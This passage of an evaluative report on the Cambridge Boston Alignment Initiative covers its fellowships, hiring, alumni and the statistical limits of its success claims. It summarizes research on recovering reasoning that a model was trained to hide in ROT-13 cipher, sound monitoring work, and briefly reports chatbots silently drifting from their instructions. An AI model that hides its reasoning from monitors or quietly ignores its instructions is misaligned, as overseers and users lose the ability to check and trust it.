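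The summer 2026 program was a much larger commitment. Thirty stipends come to $300,000, and computing allowances would have added another $300,000 if every fellow had used the full amount. That $600,000, which excludes housing, food and staff, is more than half of what CBAI spent in total in 2024. Many fellows would have used far less computing than the maximum, especially those working on policy.

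### What fellows work on

For summer 2026, CBAI divided the research into four tracks:

- **Technical AI safety** includes interpretability, formal verification (proving mathematically that software behaves as specified), the risks of many AI systems interacting, and ways for people to supervise AI on tasks they can't easily check themselves.
- **AI governance** is about laws, regulators, international coordination and other ways of shaping how companies and states use AI.
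- **Technical governance** lies between the two and includes setting standards, testing models for dangerous abilities, and controlling access to the computing power needed to train them.
- **Economics of transformative AI** covers growth, productivity, jobs and the concentration of markets.

The economics track differs considerably from the alignment papers CBAI's founders were reading in 2022. It also draws on local expertise. CBAI advertised collaboration with MIT's FutureTech group, whose office some fellows could already use in 2025, Max Tegmark's lab at MIT, and David Bau's interpretability lab at Northeastern.

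Ching Fang, then a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, became a CBAI fellow in June 2025 and wrote a technical paper with Samuel Marks of Anthropic, apparently the same Sam Marks who organized the 2022 reading groups and later sat on CBAI's board. The paper gives Fang's affiliation as Goodfire, an interpretability company, but it probably came out of the fellowship. A NeurIPS workshop on interpretability chose it as a spotlight in September 2025, and CBAI says that its first cohort had a spotlight paper at that workshop.

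"Reasoning" models write out their working before they answer, and people can read it to check what a model is doing. This check would stop being useful if models learned to write their working in a code. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) asked whether researchers could still recover the reasoning by looking inside the model.

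They needed a model whose hidden reasoning they could check, so they trained one to write its reasoning in ROT-13, a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, so that "cat" becomes "png". They started with an openly available 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained to reason. The model still gave its final answers in ordinary English.

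They then applied a technique called the logit lens. A language model processes text through many layers and, after the last one, converts its internal numbers into a prediction of the next piece of text. The logit lens applies that conversion to the numbers from an earlier layer, which gives a rough idea of what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there.

The technique worked well on the encoded reasoning. It was most accurate in the middle-to-late layers, which would make sense if the model forms the English word first and then turns it into cipher. Fang and Marks then built an automatic system that cleaned up the resulting fragments by paraphrasing them and reconstructed whole passages of reasoning with substantial accuracy. The system was unsupervised, so it needed no examples of encoded text with the correct translation.

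This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to monitor AI systems, but ROT-13 is about the easiest case. The model had probably seen plenty of it, since it is common on the internet, and the coded text still represents every letter of the English. A model that developed its own shorthand during training might never form the English words, and then the logit lens would not find them. Fang and Marks limit their conclusion to "simple forms of encoded reasoning".

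The project was well chosen for a short fellowship because it had a narrow question, an existing model and an answer the researchers could check. It is weaker evidence of what CBAI can do for a beginner, since Fang already had a PhD and several published papers.

### The expansion of 2026

CBAI said in its job advertisements that in 2026 it would run fellowships in autumn, spring and summer, double the size of the cohort and quadruple its staff. The 30 places it advertised for summer 2026 fit the plan to double the cohort.

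The growth in staff is harder to check. Built In listed 17 employees at CBAI in June 2026, but the same profile dates CBAI's founding to 1974, so the count is weak evidence. If the count is right and the team had quadrupled by then, it would have started with about four people, which is plausible for a charity of this size.

The vacancies are better evidence of what CBAI was trying to do. On June 4, 2026, the job site Jobera (2026) listed seven open positions. The table gives their advertised pay. The figure for the AI safety research manager comes from another copy of that advertisement. The last row is a position from August that CBAI described in *Operations Associate*.

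| Position | Advertised pay |
|---|---|
| Research manager, AI safety | $100,000 to $145,000 |
| Program lead, AI and biology | $110,000 to $130,000 |
| Research manager, AI and biology | $100,000 to $115,000 |
| Research manager, AI and biology (part-time) | From $60 an hour |
| Research program associate, AI safety | $100,000 to $125,000 |
| Workshops and events lead | $80,000 to $100,000 |
| Fellowship operations associate | $70,000 to $90,000 |
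| Operations associate, MAIA and CBAI | $84,000 to $90,000 |

Hiring one person for each of the six full-time positions on the June list would cost between $560,000 and $705,000 a year in salaries alone, at least half of CBAI's total spending in 2024. CBAI must have found, or expected to find, much more money than it had that year. The known grants stop in May 2025, so the source is not on record.

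CBAI had hoped that several of these people would start in May, but it was still advertising the positions in June. It may have struggled to fill them, wanted more than one person for some, or just left old advertisements up. It offered $5,000 to anyone who referred a person it hired, and a $100 gift card for referring a spring fellow. A permanent employee is worth more to CBAI than a ten-week fellow, but the gap is also consistent with a shortage of experienced people to manage the field's many willing newcomers.

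In *Research Program Associate, AI Safety*, CBAI said the associate would develop ways to match fellows with mentors, set and track research goals, and assess whether the program works. It is good that CBAI wanted to do this properly, but these duties show how much of the fellowship was still unsettled. CBAI decided to double the fellowship before it had a settled method for judging the first cohort.

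CBAI's most distinct new venture is AIxBio, a separate research fellowship on AI and biology. The concern is that advanced AI could help someone create a dangerous disease or make legitimate biological research easier to misuse. CBAI's *Research Manager, AIxBio* lists possible projects, including testing what AI models can do with biological problems and designing rules for research that could be used for good or harm.

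CBAI wanted the program lead to build almost all of the program, from choosing fellows and recruiting mentors to evaluating the results. *Program Lead, AIxBio* lists SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Coefficient Giving among the program's partners but does not specify whether either would fund it. As of June 2026, CBAI was still looking for the lead and for research managers. A first cohort may have started since then, but the advertisements show only that CBAI planned one.

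The employee hired for the August position would spend half to three-quarters of their working hours during the semester on MAIA, ordering meals, printing readings, booking rooms and tracking its budget. In 2022, student volunteers did much of this work and complained about the stress. The employee would spend most of the rest of the year on CBAI's other programs. CBAI offered a salary of at least $84,000 a year.

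CBAI's advertisements mostly give job titles, so a full list of staff names isn't possible. Maite was director of operations when she advertised for research managers, and a colleague named Emre handled inquiries about the first fellowship. The 2026 advertisements mention a director of programs and a director of MAIA. The research managers, who probably spend the most time with fellows, are not named.

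## What alumni have done and what the evidence shows

People have been involved with CBAI in very different ways. The founders and organizers of 2022 built the programs. Members of the AI Safety Student Team (AISST) and MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) attended discussions and used the offices, in some cases for years. Since 2025, research fellows have come for about two months on a stipend. Success among people in one group is not evidence about a program for another, so an organizer's impressive job does not show that the fellowship works.

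### The founders and organizers

Xander Davies, who started the Harvard group, later joined the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. His interest in AI safety grew out of his machine learning research before he started the group, so the group didn't cause it. But running the group put him in touch with established safety researchers, which may have helped him find work later.

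Samuel Marks organized the introductory fellowship while he was a doctoral student in mathematics at Harvard, and he now does alignment research at Anthropic. He worked on *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a project on getting language models to report what they have learned. The researchers trained many versions of one model, each with a different behavior they had chosen. They then trained a single small add-on that makes any of these versions state its behavior. The add-on also worked on models that had learned their behaviors in very different ways.

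Marks made a bigger change than Davies by moving from mathematics to alignment, so the Harvard group could have mattered more to him. But he was helping to teach the course in the group's first semester, so he must have been fairly convinced by then.

Three years after organizing the reading groups, Marks wrote a paper with one of CBAI's first fellows, probably as the fellow's mentor. If the 2022 groups helped keep people like him in the field, some of the groups' value lies in the newcomers those people now train, which a count of jobs would not capture.

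### Members of the student groups

The clearest account of a member changing career plans comes from Harvard Magazine's *Strategic Planning*, a profile of the student and chess master Naomi Bashkansky from her junior year. AISST then had about 60 members. One of them, Gabriel Wu, told Bashkansky that he would probably go into academia. She answered that he was one of the few people who could make a difference and that he had a duty to do so, even if academia would be more comfortable. Wu became AISST's director and planned a career in AI safety.

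Wu's account is better evidence of influence than a job title, because he had another plan and remembered what changed his mind. But it is one person's recollection, and he had not yet begun the career he was talking about. A friend's argument changed his mind, rather than anything on a syllabus, though he might never have had that conversation without the group.

Bashkansky's own research is harder to credit to AISST. She worked with Martin Wattenberg, a Harvard computer science professor, and the graduate student Kenneth Li to measure how well chatbots follow their instructions over time. They found that the chatbots gradually begin to ignore those instructions without telling the user. AISST may have prepared her for the project, but Harvard Magazine presents it as something she found elsewhere.

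The same difficulty affects the main number that MAIA gives for its research. MIT AI Alignment counts 43 papers by members and alumni, without a list of titles or a rule for what qualifies. The total could include:

- papers that people wrote before they joined, since MAIA admits applicants on the strength of earlier safety research
- papers that alumni wrote years later in full-time jobs
- work by members from other universities, or by independent researchers
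- a workshop paper and a later conference version of the same project
- papers on subjects other than AI safety

A few productive alumni could also account for most of the 43. The count is evidence that people connected with MAIA publish research, as one would expect of a club at MIT. It would be much more informative with a list of titles and the date each author joined.

MIT AI Alignment's list of employers has similar gaps. Besides OpenAI and Anthropic, it includes METR (which tests AI models for dangerous abilities), Redwood Research, the AI Futures Project (which forecasts AI progress), and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. People at these last four are much more likely to work on safety or policy than a typical employee of a company that builds AI. But the list could reflect only one person at each employer.

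### CBAI's claims about its fellows

The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) has described the results of its first cohort twice. In its call for spring 2026, it wrote that fellows had joined Goodfire and the Berkeley AI safety research center Constellation, started a research group, "been accepted into NeurIPS and ICLR" (two of the largest machine learning conferences), and presented reports to policymakers in Washington. In a later job advertisement, it again named Goodfire, added Redwood Research, and specified that the NeurIPS paper was a spotlight at a workshop.

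| Claim | Public confirmation |
|---|---|
| Job at Goodfire | Yes: Ching Fang, full-time from November 2025 |
| Spotlight paper at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop | Yes: the paper by Fang and Marks |
| Job at Redwood Research | No known name |
| Place at Constellation | No known name |
| New research group | No known name for the group or its founders |
| Papers at ICLR | No known titles |
| Reports presented in Washington | No known titles, dates or audiences |

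Both confirmed successes belong to the same person. Fang and Marks state in a footnote that Fang did the work as a CBAI fellow.

The other claims may all be true. People often change jobs without announcing it, and a policy briefing may leave no public record, so the lack of confirmation counts only slightly against them. The Redwood claim is quite plausible, because the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative listed Redwood among the institutions of the first cohort's mentors, and a mentor is well placed to recommend a good fellow. The claim that someone "joined" Constellation is vaguer, since that could mean a job, a desk or another fellowship. Presenting a report to policymakers in Washington is a real achievement for someone new to the field, but it doesn't show that anyone acted on the report.

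The timing of the ICLR claim is a problem. The spring call had a deadline of December 14, 2025, and ICLR did not announce its 2026 acceptances until late January. The previous ICLR was in April 2025, before the fellowship began. So unless CBAI edited the call afterward, it can't have meant fellowship research at the main conference. CBAI may have meant a paper that a fellow had written earlier, or it may have been careless. The job advertisement repeats the claim for a position starting in May 2026, by which time it could easily have been true.

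### Workshop papers and conference papers

Papers submitted to the main NeurIPS or ICLR conference go through months of review, in which several referees assess each paper and the authors reply. The conference rejects most submissions. A workshop is a smaller meeting on one subject, usually a day long and held alongside the conference. It has its own organizers and lighter review, and it often accepts short or unfinished work. A spotlight is a paper the organizers select for extra attention.

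The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) accepted papers of four or nine pages, and Fang and Marks's paper is about four. The workshop's deadline was August 22, which suited a two-month fellowship that began in June. The audience was large for a workshop, at over 600 people according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. A spotlight there is a good result for a summer's work, but it is not a paper at NeurIPS itself, and CBAI's spring call blurred the difference.

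A project can also appear at both a workshop and a conference. In *NeurIPS 2025* (2025), a researcher with no stated connection to CBAI reports presenting three papers at the same workshop. The following month, *Two papers accepted at ICLR 2026* (2026) announced that ICLR had accepted two of them. One was a benchmark for methods that write natural-sounding text to trigger a chosen behavior in a model, and the other was a study of how patterns in data shape the way a model arranges concepts internally. This practice is normal and proper, but it means that "a workshop spotlight and papers at ICLR" could describe fewer projects than it seems to. Nobody outside CBAI can count the projects without the papers' titles.

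### Why successes don't measure the program's effect

CBAI planned up to 15 places but hasn't published how many people took part, so its results are hard to judge even if every claim is accurate. Four fellows with new jobs would be an excellent result from a cohort of six and a more ordinary one from a cohort of 15.

If, hypothetically, 15 people took part and five got jobs in AI safety, the observed rate would be 33 percent, but with so few people the 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 12 to 62 percent. At a true rate of 12 percent, a cohort of 15 would produce five or more such jobs only about one time in 40, and at 62 percent, five or fewer would be about equally rare. The first cohort's results alone could therefore hardly show whether one fellow in eight finds such a job or more than half do.

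That calculation leaves out what the fellows would have done anyway. Fang had a PhD from Columbia, a research internship at Apple and a postdoctoral position at Harvard. In 2024, a year before the fellowship, ICLR had chosen one of Fang's papers for a talk at its main conference, which by most academic standards is a greater distinction than the workshop spotlight. Many people chosen for this kind of promise would probably do well without the program.

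In the same hypothetical example, suppose CBAI had also followed 15 similar applicants whom it turned down, and four of them had found AI safety jobs. The fellowship would then seem to have added one job. A simple 95 percent interval for the difference would run from 26 percentage points worse to 39 points better, so CBAI would learn almost nothing from the comparison. To reliably detect an improvement from 20 to 33 percent, it would need about 170 people in each group, or nearly six fellowships of 30, so it won't have a firm statistical answer for years, however carefully it collects the data.

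Programs also overlap. In *mentorship*, Claudio Verdun lists his roles as a research manager at CBAI, technical development lead at AISST, an instructor at MAIA and a mentor at SPAR, a remote research program. If a student met him in all four places and then took a job at Redwood, each program could truthfully list that student as a success, and adding up the programs' successes would count one career four times.

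### The case for CBAI

The fellowship may still have a substantial effect. Its pay and housing allow students who need to earn money over the summer to do research in Cambridge, where rent is high. A mentor can also stop a beginner from losing weeks on a question that someone has already answered. These benefits are probably greatest for people with less experience than Fang, who are also less likely to appear in a list of highlights.

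Fang's case is also consistent with CBAI having a real effect. Fang had trained in neuroscience, started a fellowship at Goodfire three months after joining CBAI, and got a permanent job there two months later. Two months to concentrate on the project and a co-author at Anthropic probably mattered more than the computing power CBAI provided, because they are much harder to get. The training run for the paper used five high-end processors for about 25 hours, which would cost about $500 at a hypothetical $4 an hour each. But Fang had already written a paper on how transformers learn from examples, so the move toward interpretability had begun before CBAI.

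If CBAI had not existed, some of its fellows might have joined ERA, which runs a similar fellowship, or MATS, a larger mentoring program. ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* lists Adam Dionne, a Harvard PhD student in applied physics, who worked on safety frameworks for future AI companies the same summer that CBAI hosted its first cohort.

This weakens CBAI's claim to have changed those people's careers, but it matters less for the field. A fellow who chooses CBAI over MATS leaves a place at MATS for somebody else. Such programs now get many more applicants than they can take, so 15 extra places probably mean about 15 more people doing supervised research. How much that helps depends on how good the last people admitted are and whether there are enough jobs for them afterward.

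### Evaluations and better data

No public evaluation of the fellowship by CBAI, its funder or an outsider is known. Open Philanthropy's grant notices give amounts and purposes but no results. It funded CBAI repeatedly, so it was presumably satisfied with what it saw, and it may have had private reports. The repeated funding is some evidence of quality, though outsiders can't judge the reasons for it.

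Similar programs publish more. ERA lists its fellows and their projects, so readers can look up everyone who took part, including those who didn't become success stories. MATS (2025) reported that its summer cohort had 98 scholars and 57 mentors. It put the posters and talks from its closing symposium online, and every scholar contributed to the poster session. But ERA also relies partly on weaker evidence. Its *Alumni outcomes* presents accounts from 12 of its more than 200 fellows, presumably not chosen at random, and one of them credits ERA with "a big counterfactual impact".

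A survey of MATS alumni from the third quarter of 2025 comes closer to what CBAI needs. *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyzes answers from 123 people, in cohorts from the first to that summer's, about where they were working, what they had published, whether they had received funding since, and how MATS had helped them. According to the analysis, engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, and their opinions about what MATS did for them are not a controlled estimate of its effect. Arb Research's earlier estimates for AI Safety Camp showed how much the people who don't reply can affect the results.

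CBAI could do better than MATS on this point because it has so few alumni. In a day or two, someone could ask everyone in the first cohort what they are doing a year later and publish the totals without names. Also asking the applicants who narrowly missed a place would take more effort, but it would give CBAI a comparison group.

CBAI plans to evaluate the program and to have a program associate design the method. But the associate would also work on how CBAI selects fellows, and CBAI would judge the associate by the fellows' results, as it does its research managers. It would be better for someone outside CBAI to do the evaluation or at least check it.
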